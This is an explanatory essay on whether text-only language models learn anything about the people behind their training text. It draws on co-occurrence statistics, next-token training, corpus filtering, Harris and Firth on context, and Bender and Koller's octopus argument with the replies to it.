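# Whether Language Models Trained Only on Text Have Any Context of the People Who Wrote It

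## How a language model is trained and what its training text leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It learns to do this from a vast quantity of writing, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and forum posts. People wrote most of it, each with a reason, a reader and a mood, at a particular time, but the program receives only the words. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether those words convey anything about the people who wrote them.

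Critics hold that a language model trained only on text learns how word forms go together and nothing of the people, purposes and situations behind them. The linguist Emily Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, adds that no communicative intent lies behind the text a model produces. Others reply that writers leave regular traces in their words, so anything that predicts text well must have picked up something about who wrote it. Bender's point is compatible with this reply, because a model could have no intentions and still hold information about the intentions of the people whose writing it was trained on. The two sides mostly agree on how training works, so this section starts there.

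### Counting which words appear together

Co-occurrence is how often words appear near one another in a body of text. To measure it, cut the text into short windows and count. Say there are 1,000 windows, with "coffee" in 50 of them, "cup" in 40, and both words in 20. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, chance would put them together in 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 windows. They meet in 20, which is ten times as often. The usual score, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of that ratio:

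$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{coffee},\text{cup})}{P(\text{coffee})\,P(\text{cup})} = \log_2 \frac{0.02}{0.05 \times 0.04} = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32 \text{ bits}$$

The bits measure surprise, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of a probability. A random window has a 4% chance of containing "cup", so the surprise at finding it there is 4.64 bits. If the window is known to contain "coffee", the chance rises to 40% and the surprise drops to 1.32 bits, and the difference is the 3.32 bits.

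Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied a score of this kind to newswire to help dictionary writers. In 15 million words of Associated Press copy, "doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7, while "a" followed by "doctors" scored 0.95. As a very rough rule, they found pairs scoring above 3 worth examining. They also counted how often each word came first. In a larger sample, "doctors" preceded "nurses" 99 times and followed it 10 times, while "man" preceded "woman" 256 times and followed it 56 times. Church and Hanks attributed such imbalances to biases "ranging from sexism to syntax". So even a table of word counts reflects some habits of the people who wrote the copy, though it averages them across a whole news agency and doesn't identify individual writers.

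### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea behind training language models to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described around 1950. A player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and is told the right letter after each wrong guess. Training a language model works in much the same way, except that each correction changes the model.

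A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given the passage "So long and thanks for", the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, passes these lists through a large network of simple arithmetic units, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which cuts the vocabulary down to four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

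The next token in the passage is "all". The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Here that is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits. If the next token had been "that", the loss would have been 3.64 bits. The loss would be zero if the model had given the correct token a probability of 1.

The training program then moves one token along. It throws away whatever the model would have guessed, supplies the true text so far ("So long and thanks for all"), and computes the next loss. Over a stretch of T predictions it takes the average:

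$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, contributed to that average, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the average. This repeats over billions of tokens. The formula has no term for the author, just as it has none for grammar or geography, so a model learns about these things only to the extent that doing so helps it predict the next token.

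Pair counting does not capture word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same unordered pairs of words, so they look identical in a co-occurrence table. Suppose the two headlines are equally common in a corpus, and the first is always followed by "hospital" and the second by "police". A predictor that registers only which words are present can do no better than give each continuation a probability of one half, which results in a loss of 1 bit each time. Using word order as well can reduce that loss to zero. Training a model to lower its loss therefore pushes it towards using order.

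Church and Hanks's ordered count would also separate these two headlines, but it still only counts pairs of words. The transformer, the network design behind current models, marks every token with its position and weighs all the earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Jurafsky and Martin say it can take into account up to hundreds of thousands of words, so a remark on page one can change the probabilities of words on page ninety.

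*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, makes a common form of the criticism by tracing language models' factual errors to their foundation in word co-occurrence. It claims that models start with ready-made word vectors computed from co-occurrence and add no new linguistic information to them. The first claim misdescribes standard practice. Millière and Buckner describe models that start from random numbers, and Jurafsky and Martin describe training that adjusts the word vectors along with everything else. The second claim is right if "co-occurrence" means the statistics of whole texts, since text-only training offers nothing else to learn from. But the word then covers every regularity in writing, including any that writers leave unintentionally, so saying that models learn from co-occurrence does not show how little they can extract.

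Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot have some capacity because a deflating description of its operations is true. For example, a piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. Rejecting this inference doesn't show that a system has the capacity, so we need evidence to determine whether a network that only predicts tokens tracks facts about authors.

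### One forum post on its way into a training set

A nurse on a night shift in 2019 might read a post by a stranger who is thinking of leaving the profession and type a 900-character reply to talk him out of it. Two years later, she might leave nursing herself.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can say exactly what would happen to the nurse's reply. *Dolma* (Soldaini et al., 2024) describes how one open English corpus of three trillion tokens was built. Its social-media portion draws on 378 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023. The filters drop comments shorter than 500 characters, which removes most of what people say to each other online, and comments with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They also drop posts that users deleted or moderators removed, and everything from a list of 26,123 banned or adult forums. If the nurse had included her phone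 number or email address, the filters would have removed her entire reply.

Her reply passes the filters but is then separated from its thread. Soldaini and colleagues tried three formats on small models: every post as a separate document, the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and the full thread in one piece. Separate documents gave the best results on their tests, and they suspected that the artificial formatting of the joined threads hurt the results. So "Don't do it, I felt the same in my second year" enters the corpus without the post that said what "it" was. The tests were things like science questions and common-sense completions, and none measured whether a model can follow who is talking to whom. A test of that might have favoured the full threads.

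Ordinary web pages are processed differently, in a way that tends to remove names. One step deletes repeated paragraphs, and Soldaini and colleagues give the example of a byline that appears under all of one author's articles. Another deletes paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, which removes most lines that give a name and a date.

| Part of the original | What reaches the training text |
|---|---|
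| The nurse's words, spelling and word order | Everything |
| What she typed about herself ("my second year") | Everything |
| The post she was answering | Nothing, because each comment stands alone |
| Her name and the date | Whatever she wrote into the reply; on web pages, sometimes a byline or dateline |
| How readers received it | Only that it had at least three votes |
| Her aim, to keep one man from resigning | What the wording gives away |
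| The audience she had in mind | What the wording gives away |
| The ward, the hour, her tiredness | Nothing, unless she mentions them or they show in her prose |
| Her later change of mind | Nothing, unless it led her to delete the reply in time |

Some of these losses result from choices, and another team could keep the threads, dates and bylines. But the writer never wrote down her aim or her tiredness, so no change to the filters would recover them. A model could only infer them, as a human reader would have to.

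Filtering also affects whose writing a model is trained on. Jurafsky and Martin warn that automatic toxicity filters often flag harmless text in African American English, and that writers from the United States and other developed countries supply a disproportionate share of training data. Bender cites survey figures that put American Reddit users at 67% men and 64% aged 18 to 29. A model might hold a good deal of information about the people who wrote its training text but rather little about people in general.

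### Base models, post-training and probes

Next-token training on such a corpus produces a base model, which continues documents. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced a second request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable way to continue a document containing such a prompt, perhaps a list of exercises.

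Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before but computing it only on the response tokens. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the response that a person or another model judged better more probable. These judgements are sometimes unsound. In one published pair, the preferred response includes the claim that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a smoothie. The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result and issue a reward.

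Many models also take in pictures. Millière and Buckner mention a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts both text and images. The "only" in the question therefore fits base models trained on text, but not the leading assistants of 2026, which also learn from images, human preferences and task rewards. When such an assistant correctly guesses a writer's age, any of these may have contributed, so the guess is weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

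Researchers can also examine a model's internal state, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. To test whether a model's internal state reflects a writer's profession, they could run a thousand texts by nurses and a thousand by engineers through the model, record the internal state for each, train the probe to tell the two groups apart on most of the texts, and test it on the rest. If the probe does clearly better than chance, the internal state contains information that distinguishes the groups. Jurafsky and Martin report that work of this general kind has found grammatical structure inside language models, although nobody labels the grammar in a pretraining corpus. Probes could in principle find information about authors in the same way.

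Probes can mislead, however. A powerful probe may learn the distinction itself rather than find it in the model, so careful experimenters also train it on randomly assigned labels and compare the two scores. If every nurse writes "ward", the probe may also be detecting only that word, and experimenters need a comparison with texts that lack such clues to show anything more. A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. To show that the information does affect them, experimenters have to alter the internal state and check whether the next-token probabilities change.

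## Context as surrounding text and context as situation

Engineers call the words a model has read so far its context. For the nurse's forum reply, that context is at most 900 characters long. A historian asking about the context of the same reply would want to know who the nurse was, whom she was answering, what time it was and what she hoped to achieve. Both uses of the word are ordinary, and people arguing about language models often shift from one to the other.

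Two opposite arguments about language models confuse the two senses of context, a mistake older than the models, and neither conclusion follows from its premise. The first is that models predict words from context very well, so they must have a grasp of context. The premise is about surrounding words, while the conclusion is about people and circumstances. The second is that models receive only surrounding words, so they have no information about the circumstances. This confuses receiving something directly with having evidence about it. A doctor reading a blood test has no direct access to the patient's liver, but she may learn a lot about it.

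### Harris's environments

The American linguist Zellig Harris applied the narrow sense of "context" most strictly. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) set out to describe a language purely by where its parts occur relative to one another. He defined a word's environment as the other elements that occur with it in an utterance, each in its own position, and the word's distribution as the sum of its environments. He held that such a description could be complete without drawing on history or meaning.

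Harris proposed that the more the environments of two words differ, the more their meanings differ, at least roughly. Suppose we remove "oculist" from a collection of sentences and ask English speakers to fill the gaps. They will accept "eye-doctor" in almost all of them. The exceptions are mostly sentences about the words themselves, such as one explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" also fits some of the gaps, but few people will offer it for a sentence about having one's eyes examined.

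He acknowledged that nobody could list all the company a word keeps or fully define its meaning that way, and that people sometimes have feelings their language gives them no ready way to express. Sahlgren goes further in *The distributional hypothesis* (2008), claiming that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. The claim depends heavily on those assumptions, since anyone who already thinks linguistic meaning consists of relations between words will find nothing missing from a good record of those relations. It does not settle what the record reveals about a writer's circumstances.

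Harris's environments contain some information about speakers. He noted that "ain't" and "am not" regularly occur in different environments, as in "ain't goin'" and "am not going", and he called the difference dialectal. So a table of distributions can separate groups of speakers even though it doesn't record who they are. His widest environment is a whole connected discourse, which may involve several people. The Dolma corpus stores the nurse's reply without the post she was answering, so by Harris's standard it omits part of the surrounding text as well as the situation.

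*What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022), a close reading of Harris and his British contemporary J. R. Firth, quotes an example from Harris that shows a limit of the method. Someone can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after meeting a Pole by chance. The capital letter distinguishes the two meanings in print, but a listener needs the rest of the conversation or some knowledge of what happened.

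### Firth and the company a word keeps

Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", the sentence that people in the field quote most often. Language Log's *Back to Bacon* (2024) calls it the implicit slogan of language-model research. Brunila and LaViolette argue that Firth and Harris had quite different theories, though researchers often cite them together as if they had shared one.

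Firth's starting point was the "context of situation", a phrase he took from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, for whom he had once worked as an assistant. According to *Malinowski's last word on the anthropological approach to language*, he thought that anyone studying language should study acts of speech together with the circumstances in which they occur, and he doubted that the word was the basic unit of meaning. He had in mind particular people doing particular things. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, turned the idea into a general scheme for describing typical, recurring events. The scheme covers:

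- the participants, their relevant features, and what they say and do;
- the relevant objects and events;
- the effect of the words.

He suggested further headings, including the religious and economic structure of the society, the age and sex of the participants, and types of speech such as orders, flattery and deception.

The famous sentence comes two pages after this list. Firth illustrates it with the word "ass", which English speakers habitually used in phrases like "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass". He calls this habitual company collocation and counts it as one of the word's meanings. Church and Hanks's word-pair scores measure something close to collocation. But Firth soon warns that collocation "is not to be interpreted as context", because context involves the whole conceptual meaning. He treats collocation as one of several levels of analysis, alongside grammar, sound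 and situation.

Firth's text therefore supports Brunila and LaViolette's reading. He treated the company a word keeps as one level of meaning within a social theory, so citing the sentence to show that this company is all there is to meaning misreads him. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that the field follows Harris's outlook while using Firth's sentence as its motto.

Firth's work still gives only limited support to critics who say that models miss the person behind the text. He wrote that describing a situation need not involve "any consideration of intention, purport or purpose", and his scheme deliberately gave little attention to individual quirks. It would include the fact that a nurse was answering a stranger, but it would not need to include her wish to keep him in the profession. He also admitted that linguists had no agreed way of classifying situations.

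Brunila and LaViolette describe the most thorough attempt to apply Firth's approach in his lifetime, a study by his student T. F. Mitchell of buying and selling in the markets of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya. Mitchell considered where and when people spoke, what they were doing, their attitudes, and their trade, class and education. He wrote that such features correlate with types of text. If they do, a transcript of haggling is also evidence about who was haggling. For this sort of reason, Brunila and LaViolette think a statistical version of Firth's approach would be reasonable.

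### Co-text, situation and human context

The linguistic term "co-text" helps distinguish the two senses. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt defines it as the text surrounding a word, token or symbol. Context is wider, and Durt quotes the linguist John Lyons, for whom it includes the relevant co-text and the relevant features of the situation of utterance. When researchers in Harris's tradition say that a word's meaning can be learned from its contexts, they mean its co-texts. The rest of context includes the situation in which someone wrote a text, the purpose of writing it, its place in a wider discussion, and the interests and moods that readers bring to it.

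Durt thinks it is a mistake to ask whether language models understand context, since they work only on co-text (the surrounding text). He asks instead how far computation over co-text can make up for missing context when a model generates language. He answers that it can do so remarkably well, because people produced the training text in situations that mattered to them, and the patterns in their words are connected to those situations. He disagrees with the computer scientist Christopher Manning that this amounts to understanding what words mean. He offers this as an outline of an answer and gives no measurements.

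Information theory can put a number on a narrower question, which is how much a text reveals about some particular fact of the situation. Call the fact S and the text T. The entropy H(S) is the average surprise, in bits, at learning the fact without having read the text, and H(S | T) is the average surprise that remains after reading it. The share of the missing information that the text supplies is then

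$$\frac{H(S) - H(S \mid T)}{H(S)}$$

Suppose half the people writing on a nursing forum are qualified nurses and half are students. Before reading a post, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of person wrote it. If reading the post always justifies 90% confidence in one answer or the other, 0.47 bits remain, so the text has removed 53% of the uncertainty. The critics would be right about this fact if the text removed 0%, while at 100% there would be nothing left to learn about it from knowing the situation.

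How much an ideal reader could infer about writers from their text will vary a lot from fact to fact. Posts on a nursing forum probably reveal a good deal about the writers' training and almost nothing about the colour of their shoes, so it is unhelpful to ask whether text contains "context" in general. A particular model may also infer much less than an ideal reader could.

Durt defines co-text as surrounding text, but in one place he stretches the term to cover sensor readings. He writes that a language model fitted with sensors would only receive more co-text, because for the model it would all be data related to other data. By the same reasoning, signals from the eyes would be co-text for a brain. The distinction between co-text and context is more useful if "text" keeps its ordinary meaning, though it then doesn't settle whether a camera would give a model context.

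The situation includes many things besides the author. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, single out what they call the human context. Their example is a sentence that begins "I'm going to...", which continues differently depending on who is speaking, to whom, where and when. A surgeon talking to a patient might continue with "make a small cut just here", and a six-year-old in the back of a car with "be sick".

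Soni and colleagues define the human context as the speaker's states and traits together with social and environmental factors. A trait, such as shyness, lasts for years, while a state, such as tiredness, may pass overnight. Because their "environmental factors" include much of the wider situation, it is clearer to use "situation" for all the circumstances and "human context" for only the author's traits, passing states and social position. Soni and colleagues argue that developers should include this information when training models, since most models have no explicit representation of authors.

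A model that has read only "I'm going to" has to spread its probability across all the ways that people who write those words continue. If the text before it is "Mum, pull over", most of that spread disappears, because those three words of co-text provide much of the information the model would get from knowing the speaker, the listener and the place.

### A builder, a reviewer and a letter home

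In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word, and the assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring when he hears it.

Suppose we train a model on transcripts of these calls from a thousand building sites. Because beams rest on pillars, it might learn that "beam" tends to follow "pillar", so the transcripts would contain some information about how buildings are constructed. But they would not show that the words are orders or that anybody fetches anything. A clerk reading out a list of stones as they left the yard could produce the same sequence. Firth, who cites Wittgenstein on orders, would have included the two men, the stones and the fetching in the context.

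In a later passage, which Lois Shawver reprints with a commentary in *Aphorism 11-20 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein questions whether "Slab!" is short for "Bring me a slab". He asks why we shouldn't instead call the long sentence a lengthening of the short one. The builder need not say the long sentence to himself while shouting the short one, and Wittgenstein suggests that the two have the same sense because they have the same use. If so, adding "Bring me a" to every line of the transcript would not supply the missing context, because the use consists of what the two men do.

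The same passage also raises a question that co-text can settle, which is whether "Bring me a slab" is one word or four. A foreigner who had heard only that sentence might take it for one long word. Wittgenstein says that we use it as four words because our language also contains sentences like "Hand me a slab" and "Bring him a slab". Harris collected facts of this kind, and ordinary English text supplies plenty of them. English text also includes stories in which a builder shouts and somebody comes running with a stone. A model trained on those stories has much more information than one trained on the calls alone.

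Durt's example is the sentence "This is a very insightful paper", which can be praise or sarcasm without changing a word. In a reviewer's report, the next sentence might be "I learned something on every page" or "I had no idea that water was wet". Either would normally show which was meant, and a model could use it as easily as a person could.

Now suppose the sentence is an entire text message between two colleagues who have just sat through the author's talk. Nothing in the message indicates which reading is right. The recipient will know at once, because he was at the talk and knows what his friend thinks of the author. A stranger who found the message could not tell which reading was right, and neither could a model, so the model's failure would not show a defect peculiar to language models. To find such a defect, we would have to compare the model with a person who has read the same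 text and knows nothing else about the writer. People tend to compare it with the recipient, who also knows the situation.

Parts of the situation can also become co-text. Suppose the nurse writes to her sister: "It's three in the morning and I'm at the desk on the ward. I'm too tired to be tactful." The hour, the place and her tiredness are part of the situation, and once she writes them down, they are also part of the co-text for everything that follows. A model can then use them to predict that the next paragraph will be blunt.

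Durt accepts that writers can describe context explicitly and that models can use the description. Text can therefore convey facts about a person's body, mood or surroundings, provided the writer mentions them or lets them show. In *Meaning, context and text*, which looks back at fifty years of work after Malinowski, Hasan (1985) asks more precisely which aspects of context a reader can always reconstruct from the language of an utterance.

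Durt also thinks trying to put all context into words would be hopeless, because there is too much of it and it is too unlike text. The letter illustrates more specific problems with descriptions. The nurse will leave out whatever her sister already knows, such as who "Dave" is and why they quarrelled in the spring, so the facts that matter most between them may be the ones she has least reason to write. Her description could also be false, since she could have written exactly the same words at noon on her sofa.

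Even when a writer describes her situation honestly, the description leaves out her reason for giving it. A woman who mentions in a letter to her sister that she is tired may be apologising in advance, or trying to make her sister feel guilty for not phoning. She could explain her reason in the letter too, but a reader could then ask why she explained it.

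## The argument that word forms alone cannot teach meaning

When the nurse writes to her sister that she is too tired to be tactful, her sister has to work out why she is saying so. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is short for natural language understanding), Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argue that understanding language means recovering what a speaker is trying to get across, and that a system trained only on text cannot learn to do this. They were writing in the days of GPT-2, but they meant the argument to cover any system trained only to predict strings of text, however much text it is trained on.

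### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument comes down to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, above all the communicative intentions that people use those forms to convey.
2. The text that trains a language model contains only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one of its sides.
4. Therefore a model trained only on text does not learn meaning.

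Bender and Koller write E for the set of expressions in a language and I for the set of communicative intentions. Meaning is then a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which is a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression with an intention it can serve. "It's cold in here" belongs to several pairs, since people use it to get a window shut, to complain about a landlord or to explain why they are wearing a coat. To understand an utterance is to get from e to the right i.

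The idea of a communicative intention goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in *Meaning* (1957) separated two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots can mean measles, whatever anybody intends. But when a speaker means something by an utterance, Grice argued, she has an intention with three parts. She wants her hearer to respond in some way, for example by believing something. She also wants him to recognise that she wants this, and to respond partly because he recognises it.

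Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife being too friendly with somebody else to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The man would learn something from the photograph even if he found it in the street, but he would learn nothing from the drawing unless he thought the person who drew it was trying to tell him something.

The nurse's "Don't do it" has the same kind of meaning as the drawing. She wants the stranger to stay in nursing, wants him to recognize this, and hopes that recognizing it will influence him. Her typing errors are evidence that she is tired, but, as with the spots, nobody means anything by them. Bender and Koller's argument concerns intended meaning, like that of the drawing. Even if it is sound, a model might still learn a good deal about writers from unintended evidence such as typing errors.

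Intentions change from one occasion to the next, so Bender and Koller add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the meaning it has on every occasion by the conventions of the language. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits her intention. The hearer recovers the standing meaning, then uses what he knows about her and the situation to guess the intention. In an example they take from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". By convention, "Napoleon" refers to a French emperor, but the hearer has to work out for himself that he should put a hand inside his coat.

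The strong version of this conclusion is that a model trained only on text learns no meaning at all, not even the standing meaning of "coconut". The weak version is only that the model has no access to what a speaker meant on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller assert the strong version, saying that form gives too little signal to learn either M or C. Yet they also grant that BERT, a language model of the time, has "probably learned something about meaning", which they call a useful but incomplete reflection of it. Part of the dispute is therefore whether an incomplete reflection of meaning counts as some meaning or none.

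### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus called O taps the cable. O is very good at spotting statistical patterns, but it starts with no English and cannot see the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies accurately, and it notices that some words turn up in similar places and might be interchangeable. It still could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B.

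At first A sends small talk about her day. Bender and Koller think O could keep up this conversation, because such talk is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent. They concede that this much fluency is possible without any contact with the world.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot build the catapult or find its faults. But B used to answer similar-looking messages about mangoes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may be satisfied. Bender and Koller intend this stage to show that a reply can seem meaningful because its reader supplies the meaning. A assumes that B wrote the reply and meant something by it.

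Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. A stock phrase won't help her. O would have to connect the words with actual sticks and bears and then reason about them, and it fails. If A survived long enough, she would notice the deception.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 respond in place of the octopus. In one completion, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest and run away. They also had the model finish the sentence "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that no pure language model could do such sums.

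### The author whom readers supply

The exchange about the catapult became the core of a better-known claim. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. It called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together according to the probabilities in its training text, without reference to meaning. People still make sense of the output because they assume, as they do with anything else in their language, that somebody is trying to tell them something, and so they imagine an author who isn't there.

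This explains well why feeling understood by a program is poor evidence that the program understands. Bender and Koller mention ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that people became attached to even though they knew what it was. But the explanation concerns people who read a model's output, so it doesn't bear on what the model may have picked up about the people who wrote its training text.

The 2021 paper also claims that a model's text does not rest on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Bender (2026) reprints the passage in *Stochastic Parrots*, a blog post from May. The absence of such exchanges is a decent reason to think that the system has no communicative intentions, but a system without intentions could still hold information about minds. A biographer may have a detailed idea of how her subject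 thought without ever having exchanged a word with him. Her case doesn't prove that a model could do the same, because she has known other people and a base model has not.

Bender's position has changed little since. In a talk on *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2024) said that artificial agents have at most a limited capacity for communicative intent, and that some language systems have none. In another talk that year, Bender (2024) agreed with Harris that similar distributions are a clue to similar meanings, but saw "nothing like understanding" in this. By 2025, when she published *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, she was also calling such systems synthetic text extruding machines. In the May 2026 post, Bender corrects people who credit her with saying that "AI" is a stochastic parrot. She rejects "AI" as a name for any technology, and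 the 2021 paper was about the risks of ever larger language models.

In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) says that people reading a text from far away or long ago use the same skills as people talking face to face. They can't check their understanding with the writer, but they still project a mind behind the words. The sister does this when she reads the nurse's letter, and it serves her well. She would do the same if a model had produced the letter, but then it would mislead her.

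### Intention and convention

What words mean depends on convention as well as on the speaker's intention, so some readers will object that meaning is not up to the speaker. If the nurse writes "left" when she means "right", she has still written "left", and a colleague who operates on the wrong knee as a result can fairly point this out.

Bender and Koller can accept this, because their relation C covers standing meaning, the meaning an expression has by convention. They hold that standing meaning must also connect with something outside language, for instance by letting us test whether a sentence is true against a model of the world, so they can make the same argument about conventions instead of intentions. Bender illustrates why this is plausible in her lecture by displaying a Japanese sentence that says that, according to the teacher, girls like Pokémon more than boys do. Someone who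 knows no Japanese sees only marks, and can't learn what they mean by looking at them longer.

The objection still weakens the argument somewhat, because the two relations are not equally hard to learn. Millions of writers share a convention and each leaves evidence of it, while an intention may occur only once. If text teaches anything about meaning, we should expect it to teach conventions first, and that would be enough to refute the strong claim but not the weak one. Some philosophers go further and hold that a word can refer to something through a community's practice, whatever goes on in the individual user.

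### Text as a trace of what people wanted

The premise is correct that training text contains only forms, but the text can still be evidence of what people wanted, as a blood test is evidence about a liver. Bender and Koller accept that forms and intentions are connected. They describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intentions into linguistic forms, and they say that whatever O learned reflects those intentions. Such a projection can lose much of the information about the intentions and still keep some.

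People also write down their intentions. For example, a forum user might add "only joking" after a remark, or a witness might tell a court what he had hoped a letter would achieve.

The natural reply is that a description of an intention is just more form. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone, because the definitions are also in Chinese. This is a serious objection to the claim that a model knows what joking is, but a weaker one to the claim that a model could learn which remarks tend to precede "only joking", who makes them and how the other person has usually reacted. Text contains this information, which helps a model predict the next token. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has argued that predicting text well can require inferring what its author believed and wanted.

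The origin of the text counts mainly against the weak claim, if "no access" means "no evidence". It does not refute the strong claim, because someone can consistently hold that a model tracks how people talk about their purposes but does not understand what a purpose is.

### Learning a relation from one side

A log lists the flags that an imaginary village flew over ten years. The village flew blue on most days and yellow in three unbroken runs of about nine days, each in winter. One flag meant "come and eat with us" and the other meant "stay away, we have fever". As premise 3 requires, the log doesn't record which was which. But most of us would guess that yellow meant fever, because of what we already know about meals and illness. A learner without that knowledge could still find out that the village had two conditions, how long each lasted and when it came.

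Michael (2020) argues in *To Dissect an Octopus* that if nobody could learn meaning from data because it isn't in the data, then nobody could learn any hidden variable. But statisticians estimate hidden variables all the time. Michael's example, which develops a suggestion by Graham Neubig, is the hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and affects what we observe. From the observations alone, a learner can sometimes recover the states and how they follow one another, but not their names.

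The missing part can be small. With ten hidden states there are 10! ways of attaching the names, so choosing the right one takes

$$\log_2 10! \approx 21.8 \text{ bits}$$

The learner also has 90 free transition probabilities to estimate, and writing each to ten bits of precision takes 900 bits. By this count, the learner gets most of the information before anybody supplies a name. But as Michael says, the learner started out knowing that a hidden Markov model produced the data, which is a very strong hint. The 21.8 bits are also enough only for a learner that already has the ten candidates in mind. O can't simply match the yellow flag to fever, because it has never met fever.

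Michael applies the idea to the octopus. Suppose O has learned from the cable how all the colour words rank from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what "light", "warm" or "saturated" means. It then climbs ashore, and A shows it an example of each extreme. O can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael finds it hard to deny that O learned the word partly under water and partly on land.

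Bender partly agreed. In an online discussion that Michael quotes, she said that a learner with a toehold somewhere could in principle combine it with the structure of language and learn a lot, though she didn't claim that such systems existed. If so, the dispute is about how big the toehold has to be. Michael thinks it could be quite small, but he argues from examples, and the lavender example assumes that O has already sorted the colour words into the right scales.

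Bender and Koller give a more realistic example, in which a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub without any record of what the programs do when they run. They call it ridiculous to expect such a model to execute a program, and they think this shows what is missing from the training data. But programmers write tests into their code. A line beginning `assertEquals(square(7),` almost certainly continues with 49, so predicting the next token there amounts to running `square` on 7.

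Bender and Koller had already replied to this objection that a developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret such tests, which would give it some grounding beyond form. Michael answers that the developer need not do anything special, because the tests come up in the ordinary course of predicting tokens. I think Michael has the better argument, since next-token training penalises a wrong number after `assertEquals` exactly as it penalises any other wrong token. But he also cautions that programmers choose what to test, and if their choices are systematically skewed, a model may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* studies such assertions mathematically and finds that how much a model can learn from them depends on the language.

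Bender and Koller's best evidence that learning a language takes more than exposure to it comes from studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker taught infants from English-speaking homes to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds, but Mandarin television and radio did not. Toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form either.

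The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts rejects that last step. In an interview, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he says that a machine may learn differently from a human and still arrive at the same place, and that nobody has shown him why the end state could not be the same in kind. He also thinks that models are forming a mapping from linguistic forms to concepts. His first point is logically sound, since facts about toddlers set no limit on other learners. His second is harder to apply to a base model trained on plain text. According to Luohan Academy, he credits some of the recent progress to contextual and sensory information and to human feedback, and such a model receives none of these.

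Bender and Koller say their argument does not apply to a system whose training data goes beyond form, such as one trained on reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. As of 2026, the training data of every leading assistant goes beyond form, so the argument does not apply to them.

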